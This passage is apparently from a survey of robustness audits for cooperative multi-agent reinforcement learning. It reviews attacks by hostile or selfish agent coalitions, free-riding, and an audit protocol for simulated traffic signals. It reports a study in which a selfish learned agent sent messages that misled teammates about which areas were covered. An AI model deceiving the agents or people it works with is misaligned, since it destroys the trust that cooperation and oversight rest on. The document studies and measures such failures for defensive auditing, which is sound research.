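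The arithmetic uses agent numbers, so it guides the search usefully only if agents with nearby numbers play similar roles. In step 4, a critic from cooperative training may give poor estimates for harmful actions, because its estimates are based on everyone acting well. Zhou and Liu train a new critic with Sarsa, a method that learns from the actions agents actually take, while the frozen team plays with some random actions mixed in. RTCA then slightly alters the chosen agents' observations so that their own policies select the harmful actions.

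Zhou and Liu tested the framework on StarCraft II tasks, where a team of learned units fights a computer-controlled army. The table shows how often teams trained with QMIX won. The gradient attack picks its victims at random and pushes each one away from its usual action, without considering the rest of the team. The learned attack uses a MAPPO attacker trained with every agent as a victim.

| Team | No attack | RTCA, one victim | RTCA, two victims | Gradient attack, two victims | Learned attack, two victims |
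|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97% | 84% | 29% | 42% | 100% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 52% | 10% | 13% | 93% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 32% | 0% | 13% | 81% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 35% | 6% | 6% | 74% |

A tester who ran only the learned attack would have called the Marines robust, even though RTCA cut their win rate to 29 percent. Zhou and Liu attribute the learned attack's weaker result to the huge number of altered observations the attacker had to choose from.

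The evidence for the search itself is weaker. Each figure comes from 32 games, so the difference between 10 and 13 percent is a single win. RTCA and the gradient attack also choose harmful actions differently, so the table cannot show how much the choice of victims contributed. Because RTCA can pick new victims at every step, it resembles an intruder moving through the network more than a coalition with fixed members.

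Li and colleagues keep the group fixed for a whole episode and give the attacker full control of it. To avoid training an attacker for every possible group, they use recordings of the cooperating team to estimate how far its return would fall if certain agents turned hostile. The estimates correlated strongly with the results of attacks they trained (0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a taxi-matching task). They then search for a group by adding one agent at a time.

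In 17 of 18 tests, at least one version of this search found a more damaging group than random choice and four other methods, including RTCA, but the size of the advantage varied. With 36 hostile taxis out of 100, the best version cut the return to 652, against 884 for a random group. With eight hostile agents out of 64 in the battle, it cut the return to 282, against 298 for a random group, a small difference given the spread of 77 around the random result. The exception was the test with 16 hostile taxis out of 100, where choosing the agents with the most connections cut the return to 141, random choice cut it to 172, and the two versions of the search cut it to 154 and 187. Any audit should therefore include random groups and simple rules for comparison.

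A search that adds one agent at a time can also miss coalitions whose members gain only by acting together. In the three-agent game from the previous section, no agent gains by defecting alone, so a search for a profitable first member finds none. Testers can start from pairs instead, and a five-by-five grid of traffic signals has only 40 adjacent pairs. Li and colleagues also search for damage, which suits testing against hostile coalitions. Signals that share an owner, a contractor or an avenue may be better candidates for self-interested coalitions.

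### Single traitors, and failures with no adversary

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they called the first robustness-testing framework for cooperative teams. They trained QMIX and MAPPO on two StarCraft tasks, one with five units a side and one with eleven. Without interference, the teams won 97 to 100 percent of 32 games. The framework then tested them in three ways:

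- In the state test, small changes to the agents' observations cut QMIX's wins to 9 percent on the smaller task and 0 on the larger. MAPPO kept 66 and 31 percent.
- In the reward test, the researchers reversed the sign of the largest 10 percent of rewards during training. None of the resulting teams won a game, and the agents mostly learned to run away.
- In the action test, one agent became a "traitor" that trained to make its frozen teammates lose. Three of the four teams then won nothing, and QMIX won 6 percent on the larger task.

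The action test is an early best-response audit with a coalition of one. Guo and colleagues also checked whether the team did worse only because it was effectively one fighter short. On an existing version of the larger task, ten trained Marines beat eleven opponents almost every time, so the traitor did more harm than an absent teammate would. The comparison isn't exact, because those ten had trained as a team of ten. A closer control would make one member of the team of eleven stand idle.

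Trained teams also fail when no agent works against them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions from which ordinary agents do badly together, without adding an adversary or altering the agents' observations or actions.

Their method, DisQ, works with Q-learning. Agents that share a reward should expect similar returns from the same situation, so disagreement suggests trouble. If $Q_i^{\max}(s)$ is the return agent $i$ expects from its best action in state $s$, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

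$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right|.$$

If three agents expect $-40$, $-44$ and $-50$, then $D = 4 + 10 + 6 = 20$. DisQ measures $D$ at the start of 25 episodes and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of those values. After that, it simulates only the starting positions above the threshold.

For these comparisons, Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its return is in roughly the bottom 5 percent of returns from random testing. In one task, a speaker must tell a listener which landmark to visit. With separately trained agents, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, a rate of 5 percent. A genetic search for bad starting positions raised the rate to 11 percent, and adding DisQ raised it to 23 percent, with 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes.

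DisQ did not always help. When three agents with a common network had to spread out over landmarks, DisQ with random starting positions found failures less often than random testing did. In a zombie-fighting game it made no real difference, and in 63 to 85 percent of failures the agents' disagreement never crossed the threshold. A low return also doesn't prove poor coordination, since one agent may have played badly. When two separately trained agents had to spread out, they collided in 48 percent of failures and 22 percent of other episodes, which is some more direct evidence of poor coordination.

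The method needs a separate value estimate from each agent, so it can't be used with the usual form of MAPPO. It wouldn't suit MA2C either, because each traffic signal in MA2C trains on a differently weighted reward, and there is no reason to expect their value estimates to agree.

### Controls that make an audit informative

Gross and colleagues' results show why an audit needs a run with no coalition present. Without it, testers may blame a coalition for failures the team already had. They may also call a team robust when its return fell only slightly because it was already performing poorly. Suppose an attack takes one team's return from $-400$ to $-600$ and another's from $-850$ to $-900$. The second team loses less, but the first still does much better under attack.

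To show that coordination matters, testers need to compare the coalition with the same number of agents deviating independently. They can train each member alone against the frozen team and then combine the resulting policies. If three agents trained separately do as much damage as three trained together, the damage should not be attributed to collusion.

Testers can compare the learned attacker with a fixed selfish script, such as one that always gives one avenue a green light, to avoid mistaking the attacker's failure to learn for the team's robustness. If the script gains more, the attacker needs more training or a better method. Audits of free-riding also use both a learned defector and a scripted one.

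The script has to run against the trained team. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with mixed motives, includes an audit in which one agent halves its contribution while the others keep theirs fixed. Every policy tested got the same result in a given environment because the policies never chose any of the actions. Such an audit measures the environment's incentive to defect, but testers could mistake it for a result about the team. The benchmark also has a useful set of scripts that vary the timing of defection, from the first step to the last.

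Testing a range of coalition sizes keeps testers from generalising from one size. Testing only single agents would miss the pair in the three-agent game. *Learning to Contest* (2026) reports the reverse for a team of six trained to resist free-riders, where a lone free-rider gained most and larger groups gained almost nothing. The paper attributes this to more defectors leaving less cooperation to exploit. The members of each group also shared one policy, which may have made it harder for them to divide roles.

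If the team was trained against coalitions, the audit should also include one that was not used in training. Otherwise testers may mistake an ability to handle the training coalitions for general robustness. The new coalition should have different members and a different learning method, and preferably a different objective. Testing a retrained team against an old attacker can also overstate robustness, because that attacker learned to exploit the team's earlier policies.

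### An audit protocol for the traffic grid

This version suits the simulated grid of 25 signals. The amounts are illustrative.

1. Record the baseline. Freeze the signals and run 200 one-hour episodes with no coalition. Save the team's return, each signal's reward and the average trip delay, since the queues that detectors count are only a proxy.
2. State the threat. For example, the members want to reduce delay on one avenue, act on their own histories and report their action probabilities honestly. Run a separate audit for a hostile objective.
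3. Screen the candidates. Give 50,000 training steps each to the 25 single signals, the 40 adjacent pairs, the 30 straight runs of three, the 10 complete rows and columns, and 20 random trios. These 125 candidates need 6.25 million steps, about six times the team's original training.
4. Train the finalists. Take the best candidate of each size (one, two, three and five signals) and the next best overall. Start from the team's own policies, and use two algorithms and three seeds for each finalist, with a million steps per run. The 30 runs cost 30 times the original training. Plot the gain as it grows.
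5. Run the controls. For each finalist with more than one member, train the members separately. Run a script that favours the avenue, and test the attackers on a copy of the team with a planted weakness. If the team has trained against coalitions, include a finalist that it has not met.
6. Measure on 200 new traffic seeds. Report the coalition gain, the team loss, the change in trip delay and the reward of the worst-affected signal, with the spread across training and traffic seeds.
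7. State the result with its limits. "We screened 125 coalitions and trained five fully, and the largest gain was 3 percent" is a claim this audit can support. "The grid is robust to coalitions" is not.

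## Coalitions that set out to lower the team's reward

A hostile coalition trains much as the team did. Its members share one reward, but that reward is the negative of the team's. If $\mathbf{a}_C$ is the members' joint action and $\mathbf{a}_{-C}$ is everyone else's, the coalition looks for

$$\max_{\pi'_C}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_{C,t}, \mathbf{a}_{-C,t})\right], \qquad \mathbf{a}_{-C,t} \sim \pi_{-C}.$$

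As in any best-response audit, the frozen policies $\pi_{-C}$ are part of the coalition's environment. A single hostile agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, while several hostile agents form a cooperative team with its own credit-assignment problem.

### False observations and replaced policies

An attacker can make an agent behave harmfully by altering its observations or replacing its policy. For a traffic signal, that means faking the detector readings or taking over the controller. If the readings are faked, the signal's own policy still picks the phase, so the attacker has to find readings that lead it to pick a bad one. A replaced policy can take any available action, but it affects neighbouring signals only through the real effects of its actions, such as holding back cars. Strictly, only agents with replaced policies can form a coalition, because members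 of a coalition choose their own behaviour. The early evidence came from attacks that falsified observations.

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they believed was the first study of cooperative learners under attack. Their team of two Stalkers and three Zealots had trained with QMIX to fight an equal force in StarCraft II. The attack targeted one Stalker in two steps:

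1. A learner takes control of the Stalker and finds out which actions cost the team most, while the other four units follow their usual policies.
2. During the game, an algorithm alters the Stalker's observation until its own network prefers the harmful action.

The second step requires the network's weights. The observation had 96 features, each between $-1$ and 1. Changing one feature, such as the Stalker's health, tended to raise or lower the values of all actions together, so the algorithm changed two at a time. The changes added up to 8.3 on average, about the same as moving four features across their full range. Some harmful actions were too far from the Stalker's preferred action to induce this way, and one version of the first learner was penalized for choosing them.

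The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9 percent to zero. Altering the observations did almost as much damage as controlling the Stalker directly. However, lowering the win rate did not require a sophisticated attack. Lin and colleagues also give a figure of 3.4 percent, apparently a win rate, for a Stalker that acted at random. The team could hardly win on this map with any unreliable Stalker, so the fall in reward is more informative than the fall in win rate.

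### Teammates in unfamiliar situations

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues replaced the actions of one agent, which they called the compromised agent, and left its teammates' observations and policies unchanged. Two of their three agent teams had trained with MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic with access to every agent's actions during training.

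The table shows their most damaging attack, in which the attacker interferes at every step. An attacker with full access knows the reward and every agent's policy. An attacker without this access watches the team at work, infers the reward and trains copies of the policies. The last column gives results for the attacker with full access.

| Task | Method | Reward drop, full access | Reward drop, no access | Effect on the task |
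|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three landmarks | MADDPG | 33.1% | 33.0% | Landmarks covered: 1.61 to 0.56 |
| Two agents hide a target from an opponent | MADDPG | 86.6% | 85% | Distance from target: 0.16 to 0.69 |
| Three Marines fight three others | QMIX | 84% | 89.6% | Games won: 95.5% to 0% |

The attack was barely weaker without access, and in StarCraft the attacker without access did slightly better. The reward percentages are hard to compare across tasks. In the landmark task, the attack that cut the reward by a third also cut the number of landmarks covered by 65 percent.

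The attack in the table is designed to interfere when the compromised agent strongly prefers one action, on the theory that those moments matter most. This timing can't explain the results in the table, where the attacker interferes at every step, although Liu and colleagues credit it for the attack's strength. It may explain the results at lower rates of interference. When the attacker with full access interfered in a quarter of steps, the Marines won 18 percent of games if the attacker chose the steps and 32 percent if the steps were random.

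Liu and colleagues' explanation for the damage is that the compromised agent pushes its teammates' networks "off distribution", into situations that were absent from training. The teammates' observations are accurate, but no cooperating agent would have produced them. One of the paper's four attacks aims for this effect directly. It looks for actions $a^*_m$ by the compromised agent $m$ that change its teammates' behaviour as much as possible:

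$$\max \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(\mathbf{a}_{-m,t} \mid a_{m,t}, s_t)\,\Big\|\,p(\mathbf{a}_{-m,t} \mid a^*_{m,t}, s_t)\Big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a teammate normally goes left with probability 0.9 and the attack reduces this to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If the teammate's behaviour does not change, the divergence is zero.

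Replays of the landmark task fit the explanation. In one, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. The coverage figures also fit it. If each of the three agents accounted for a third of the landmarks covered, losing one agent would leave about 1.07 landmarks covered. All four attacks left fewer than 0.6 covered when they had full access and interfered at every step, so the other two agents probably did worse than usual as well.

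The hiding task fits Liu and colleagues' explanation less well. When the compromised agent left its post, its teammate carried on as before when it should have adjusted. The attack designed to change teammates' behaviour was also among the least harmful in that task. Liu and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar the teammates' observations became, so their explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

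### Steering the majority

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack that steers teammates towards particular bad combinations of actions, since large changes in their behaviour are not necessarily harmful. The attack, AMI for short, takes its name from "minority influence", the social psychology term for a few people swaying a larger group.

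The attacker first needs a measure of its influence. An obvious candidate is the mutual information between its action $a^\alpha$ and a teammate's next action $\hat{a}_i$:

$$I(a^\alpha; \hat{a}_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}^\nu) = H(\hat{a}_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}^\nu) - H(\hat{a}_i \mid s, a^\alpha, \mathbf{a}^\nu).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathbf{a}^\nu$ is the teammates' current joint action. The attacker can shrink the second term by going along with its teammates, so that its own action predicts theirs without changing them. AMI therefore drops that term and keeps only the part that reflects the attacker's effect on others.

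It then adds a target. During training, a second learner called the oracle sees the whole state and proposes a harmful next action $a_i^\tau$ for each teammate. The oracle earns the attacker's original reward $r^\alpha$, so it learns which combinations of mistakes hurt the team most over time. The attacker itself trains on

$$r^{\mathrm{AMI}} = r^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i d(p_i, a_i^\tau),$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted distribution of teammate $i$'s next action, averaged over the attacker's own possible actions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence. When actions are discrete, $d$ is minus the total difference between $p_i$ and certainty of the target. Suppose a teammate has three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the target is the first. The difference is $0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6$. If the attacker's behaviour shifts the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the difference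 falls to 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the influence term improves from $-0.16$ to $-0.08$.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that start scattered around an arena and must gather in one place. One robot was the attacker, using a policy that was trained in simulation and then frozen. The researchers ran ten real-world trials for each attack method. AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than the best rival attack's, and the differences from all the rivals were statistically significant.

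The score was the distance between all the robots, so an attacker could earn points simply by driving away. Under the rival attacks, the attacker drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine followed the attacker instead of joining the group. The attacker therefore did steer another robot on physical hardware, although the remaining eight still gathered correctly.

AMI beat rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 were in StarCraft, and in the other six agents controlled the joints of a simulated robot. A StarCraft battle of ten Marines against eleven illustrates a bad joint action. The attacker drew some teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups and the first group died before the second arrived. The survivors kept moving and shooting, but they fired at different enemies instead of killing them one at a time.

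Removing either part of the design weakened the attack in the two tasks where Li and colleagues tested this. In one of those tasks, restoring the term that the design drops made the attack weaker than that of a plain attacker with no influence reward.

### Attackers that pool their observations

AMI uses one attacker. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) placed two to four attackers in StarCraft teams trained with MAPPO. At each step, a Transformer, a network that can learn which attackers' observations are relevant to one another, combines their observations into a shared summary. Each attacker then acts on this summary and its own observation. For comparison, they ran AMI and four other attacks with the same number of attackers, each acting on its own observation without coordination.

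Each cell below gives the best uncoordinated score, then the pooled score. Scores are the attackers' reward averaged over five random seeds, and a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Team | Two attackers | Three attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 16.39 / 17.31 | 18.28 / 18.70 | 18.24 / 19.41 |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 16.02 / 17.05 | 17.43 / 18.17 | 18.59 / 18.87 |
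| 8 Marines | 13.29 / 13.68 | 15.49 / 15.58 | 16.86 / 17.07 |
| Marines, Marauders and a Medivac | 15.51 / 15.66 | 17.75 / 18.01 | 19.14 / 19.16 |

Pooling gave the highest average in all twelve tests, but its advantage ranged from 0.1 to 6.4 percent, and some of the gaps are too small to mean much. With two attackers among the Marines, Marauders and Medivac, the lead was 0.15, while the best uncoordinated score had a standard deviation of 0.41. Adding attackers made far more difference. On that map, going from two uncoordinated attackers to four raised the best score by 3.63, and pooling then added 0.02. Niu and colleagues report the attackers' reward but not the win rate, so the results don't show how many more games the teams lost.

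*CAMA* also includes two modes that make the attackers harder to detect, and both scored below the always-on mode in every test.

Niu and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem that pooling never reduces the damage a coalition can do. The proof runs as follows:

1. Each attacker can recover its own observation from the pooled information.
2. A pooling coalition can therefore copy any uncoordinated plan by ignoring the extra information.
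3. The best plan in the larger set is at least as damaging as the best plan in the smaller one.

The first step holds only if combining the attackers' observations doesn't lose information that any attacker had on its own. An average alone would fail this condition, since readings of 2 and 4 have the same average as readings of 1 and 5. *CAMA* meets the condition by letting each attacker keep its own observation. The argument also holds only if the teammates' policies are frozen. If teammates could respond to the attackers sharing information, the extra information might hurt the attackers.

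The third step compares the best possible plans, which training may not find. A pooling attacker has more inputs to process, so with limited training it could learn a worse policy than an attacker that observes less. Niu and colleagues' pooled attackers never did worse on average, but the theorem does not guarantee this for learned policies.

Their own results include a similar shortfall. With the six Zealots, AMI's score fell from 18.28 to 17.64 when a fourth uncoordinated attacker joined. The best group of four can do at least as much damage as the best group of three, since the fourth member could always keep following its trained policy. If the score counts the same losses in both cases, the fall must come from imperfect learning or chance. Niu and colleagues suggest that the attackers interfered with one another. The standard deviation across the runs with four attackers was 0.56, so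 chance is hard to rule out.

### How much access an attacker needs

Researchers call an attack "black-box" if it works without the victims' network weights, but it may still need a lot of other access. The AMI attacker, for example, trains against the real policies in a simulator and receives a reward for every success. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies an attacker without most of this access. The attacker never sees the agents' actions, rewards or policies and cannot train in the environment. It can only add small changes, up to a limit $\epsilon$ per feature, to what the agents observe. No agent turns against the team, so this isn't a coalition, but it suggests how little an attacker needs to know.

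In the first version, called Misalign, the attacker can also read the observations. It trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the others', written $o_{-i}$, and then searches for the changes that make the prediction error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\| f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \right\|^2$$

as large as possible. The idea is to make the agents disagree about the world. Two agents that must intercept a moving target together will fail if each sees it in a different place.

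In the second version, the attacker cannot read anything. It adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation. The patterns are orthogonal so that they push the agents in unrelated directions. With two agents and two features, the patterns could be $(+\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ and $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$.

Andam and colleagues ran both attacks on 22 tasks in simulated foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft. In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that learned to imitate the agents from their recorded actions. On two StarCraft maps, Misalign came close to an attack with full access to the policies. Observations from only 1,000 steps could be enough to train Misalign's prediction network, and the attack remained effective when it altered the observations of at least half the agents.

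The attacks were weaker when the attacker had less information or a smaller $\epsilon$. Misalign was less effective when agents saw little of one another's surroundings, because their observations were then hard to predict. On three of the six StarCraft maps, the blind attack did little better than random noise. The largest slowdown lengthened a foraging episode by 285 percent, but it required an $\epsilon$ of 0.75. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the same task took only 6 percent longer.

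These attackers know very little, but Andam and colleagues assume that they can already write to the agents' inputs, often to many of them at once. They do not specify how the attackers gained this access. Protecting the sensors and the links between them may therefore matter more to an operator than keeping the policies secret.

### Sabotage and profit

In all these experiments, the victims had trained without an attacker. *Model and Method*, a paper on poisoning a team during training, warns that attacks on already trained teams may exaggerate the danger because the learner never had a chance to anticipate them. Wolfpack and an attack that breaks up interactions between agents are used mainly in training, so that teams can learn to anticipate attacks.

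The largest team loss that a hostile coalition can cause is an upper bound on the loss from a self-interested coalition with the same members and information. If three traffic signals could lower the team's return by at most 200, a plan to favour their own avenue could not lower it by more than that. The loss caused by a trained attacker can't be used as this upper bound, because it is only a lower bound on the largest possible loss.

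The size of the damage doesn't show whether anyone would profit from causing it. In most of Liu and colleagues' StarCraft attacks, the compromised Marine stayed away until its teammates were dead and then walked into enemy fire. This sabotage was effective, but a Marine rewarded for its own survival would not act this way. Likewise, a hostile traffic signal might block its own avenue to jam the network, but a self-interested signal would not, because it needs traffic on that avenue to keep moving.

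Training a coalition to lower the team's return can also miss schemes that benefit its members. When traffic signals only shift delay from their avenue to the cross streets, the team's return doesn't change, so this training doesn't reward the plan. Some of what the attackers learned could still help a coalition seeking its own gain. The robot that drew a teammate away from the group showed that one agent can use ordinary movements to steer another, and a self-interested agent might do the same to clear its own path.

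## Coalitions that free-ride on cooperative teammates

An agent free-rides when it benefits from its teammates' cooperation without contributing its share. Unlike a hostile agent, which tries to make the team fail, a free-rider depends on the others continuing to cooperate, because there is little to gain if they stop. Most of the evidence concerns a single free-rider, and the few tests with larger groups should be interpreted with caution.

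### One selfish agent and its messages

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes an early case. Its simulated agents move on a grid and send messages to others within range. Each message is a list of numbers that encodes what the sender observes, and the receivers' networks use it to choose actions.

In the coverage task, six agents must visit every free cell, and an agent earns a reward only for entering a cell that no agent has visited. The split version counts only the cells on one side of the map. In the path-planning task, 16 agents must reach their own goals, and no two can occupy the same cell.

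Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then froze the team and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. Finally, the other agents resumed learning alongside it. The table gives the selfish agent's average return first and its teammates' second.

| Task | All cooperate | Selfish agent without messages | Selfish agent with messages | After teammates relearn |
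|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.5 / 58.6 | 103.7 / 45.6 | 32.9 / 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 27.6 / 47.5 | 90.9 / 34.8 | 10.4 / 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 17.8 / 28.0 | 37.7 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 27.1 |

Without messages, the selfish agent received a lower return than its teammates and than an average member of the cooperative team. With messages, its return rose by 112 to 229 percent. This was 30 to 72 percent higher than the return of an average cooperating member, a comparison that is closer to the coalition gain.

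The selfish agent's teammates could lose far more than it gained. In path planning, it earned about 9 more than a cooperating member, while its 15 teammates together lost about 300.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The cooperators' messages matched what they had observed, but the selfish agent's messages gave its teammates a false picture of which areas the team had already covered. The selfish agent had received no reward for deceiving them. In an environment where the agents had nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference.

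The selfish agent had a considerable advantage in training because its learning algorithm calculated gradients through its teammates' frozen networks, which showed how a small change in a message would alter their actions. An outsider would need those networks or good copies to do the same. The experiments had only one selfish agent, so they don't show whether two could do better by sending consistent false messages.

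### Why fair teams leave something to take

A team trained on the sum of its members' returns may leave one member with nothing if that raises the total. Designers who want to prevent this can train on a welfare function that gives more weight to the worst-off. A common choice is the generalised Gini welfare,

$$W(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_k w_k\, u_k^{\uparrow},$$

where $u_k^{\uparrow}$ are the agents' returns sorted from lowest to highest and the weights $w_k$ decrease. Take three agents with returns of 4, 10 and 12 and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their welfare is $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. One more unit adds 1 to the welfare if it goes to the poorest agent, but only 0.25 if it goes to the richest.

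Agents trained this way learn to leave resources for whichever agent has the least. If one agent stops doing this, it can take what the others leave. The worst-off agent stays worst off, so the others keep leaving resources for it and the free-rider keeps taking them.

Resisting may not help either. If two agents destroy a unit by both reaching for it, the worst-off agent gets nothing whether it yields or resists, so a cooperative team has no reason to resist.

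### The graded-contention game

*Learning to Contest*, a June 2026 preprint by independent researcher Can Savcı, examines what changes when a contested resource is only partly lost. Its experiments use small abstract games.

In the main game, six agents play for 100 steps. Each step offers one unit of a resource, and every agent either claims it or yields. If $m$ agents claim, each claimer receives

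$$g(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = 1,\\ (1-c)/m & \text{if } m \ge 2, \end{cases}$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, is the share that contention wastes. With $c = 0.5$, a lone claimer gets the whole unit, two claimers get 0.25 each, and five get 0.1 each. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least so far.

If every member of a team always yields, the team shares the resource fairly without having learned to take turns, because the game hands out each unclaimed unit by need. Savcı acknowledges this and limits his statement that the game has no central allocator to the steps on which somebody claims a unit.

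Suppose a free-rider claims and no one else does except, possibly, the worst-off cooperator. The proof that this cooperator should contest compares its two choices:

1. If it yields, the free-rider is the only claimer and gets 1. The cooperator gets 0.
2. If it claims, there are two claimers and each gets $(1-c)/2$.
3. For any $c$ below 1, $(1-c)/2$ is more than 0, so contesting pays the cooperator and also reduces the free-rider's share.

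The cooperator earns a reward of 0.35 for contesting when $c$ is 0.3, but only 0.05 when $c$ is 0.9. Each contest lowers the six agents' total return by $c$, so a team trained on that total, including the free-rider's return, would do better to yield. Savcı instead trains the cooperators on the average of their own returns minus the standard deviation of those returns. The training algorithm therefore has to be told which agents are defectors, although the finished policy has to infer this from their behaviour.

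The proof covers a single step with a known free-rider. Over a whole episode, a cooperator doesn't know how many free-riders there are, and contesting when there are none wastes the resource.

### What the trained teams achieved

*Learning to Contest* measures exploitation with a free-ride factor. If $n_{\text{def}}$ of the $N$ agents are defectors, and together they collect $U_{\text{def}}$ of the $U_{\text{all}}$ units delivered, the factor is

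$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{def}} / U_{\text{all}}}{n_{\text{def}} / N}.$$

The factor is the defectors' share of everything delivered divided by their fair share, so a factor of 1 is fair. With six agents, a lone defector that takes 30 of 100 units has a factor of $6 \times 30 / 100 = 1.8$, and one that takes everything has a factor of 6.

Savcı's own policy takes as input how much each agent has collected, which agent has the least, and how often each has claimed. An attention network combines this information, so the response can depend on how many agents are grabbing. The policy learns through six rounds of league training. In each round, the cooperators train against a pool of all earlier defectors, and then a new defector trains against the cooperators and joins the pool.

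For comparison, he trained three fair teams without defectors. One maximised the Gini welfare directly. Another used FEN, which rewards an agent when the team's average return is high and its own return is close to that average. The third used SOTO, from *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each SOTO agent has a self-oriented network trained to maximise its own return and a team-oriented network trained to maximise the welfare of all. The team-oriented network receives the self-oriented network's recommended actions as input.

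Savcı then froze every team and trained a fresh defector against it. The ranges cover waste levels from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Team | Share delivered without a free-rider | Free-ride factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gini welfare | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| FEN | 0.68–0.98 | 3.0–6.0 |
| SOTO | $1-c$ | 1.0 |
| League-trained | 0.98 | 1.20–1.51 |
| Central need-based allocator | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The Gini team always yielded, so a lone defector took everything. In the SOTO team, everyone always claimed, so a defector gained no advantage. But at a waste of 0.9, each SOTO agent collected about 1.7 units, a tenth of the 16.7 it would have collected without contention. FEN teams ended up either always yielding or always claiming, depending on the random seed.

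The league-trained team came close to the central allocator on both measures. It also delivered 83 to 96 percent of the resource with the trained defector present, so it did not keep the factor low by wasting most of the resource.

Training against an opponent that learns seems to matter more than the league. A team trained against a fixed defector, one that always claimed, had factors of 1.90 to 2.24 when it faced a trained defector. Training with one or four learning defectors worked about as well as the league at the two waste levels where Savcı compared them.

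His explanation for why the other fair teams failed is less well supported. He gave their objectives the same league training, and none of them became both efficient and hard to exploit at waste levels above 0.3. He concludes that the objective made the difference. But those teams also used a simpler network without attention, and a separate comparison showed that the network mattered too: a version that averaged over the agents had a factor of 1.78, against 1.57 for attention with the same amount of training. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the network.

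### Deterrence and immunity

At waste levels of 0.5 and 0.9, the defector trained against the league-trained team claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of an episode, then claimed on about 65 percent of steps in the last quarter. By then, the cooperators had little time left to punish it.

This is deterrence, because the team makes claiming unprofitable and a defector that responds to rewards therefore holds back. An immune team would be unharmed by anything a defector did. To test for immunity, Savcı ran a committed defector, a script that claims at every step regardless of punishment.

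| Waste $c$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained defector | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Committed defector | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

The two rows come from separate training runs, although the second set of runs gave similar results for the trained defector. The two defectors did about equally well at the lowest waste level, but at the highest, the committed defector took 65 percent of everything delivered, while the trained one took 20 percent.

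Savcı concludes that the committed defector extracts more, but the factor measures its share of a total that may have been small. When a defector claims at every step and $c$ is 0.9, each step delivers either 1 unit, all to the defector, or 0.1 units, split between the defector and the cooperators that contest. A 65 percent share then means that the defector had the resource to itself on only about 4 to 12 of the 100 steps, depending on how many cooperators contested the other steps, so it would have collected 9 to 14 units. A cooperating agent would get 16.7, and the trained defector got about 19.

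This estimate assumes that all five runs were close to the average. A run in which the cooperators hardly responded would raise the defector's average haul considerably. If the estimate is roughly right, the committed defector reduced both its own haul and the team's total, which fell to only 14 to 21 units out of 100. An operator might see this from a broken controller or a saboteur, but not from a self-interested agent. An audit that reports units as well as shares would distinguish a self-interested agent from the other two.

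The threat also becomes harder to sustain as waste rises, because a cooperator that contests gets only 0.05 at $c = 0.9$ and nothing at $c = 1$. At $c = 1$, Savcı found that hand-written rules, such as tit-for-tat on observed claims, held learning defectors to a factor of exactly 1.0, while league-trained policies held them to about 1.8. The rules punished reliably, but the learned policies did so only some of the time. However, he had tuned the rules to a known kind of defector, and at lower waste levels permanent punishment would destroy resources that the cooperators could have shared.

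Three variants of the game show how much depends on what contesting pays:

- With three resources at once, a lone free-rider can monopolise only one of them, so the factor cannot exceed 2. The league-trained team averaged 1.60.
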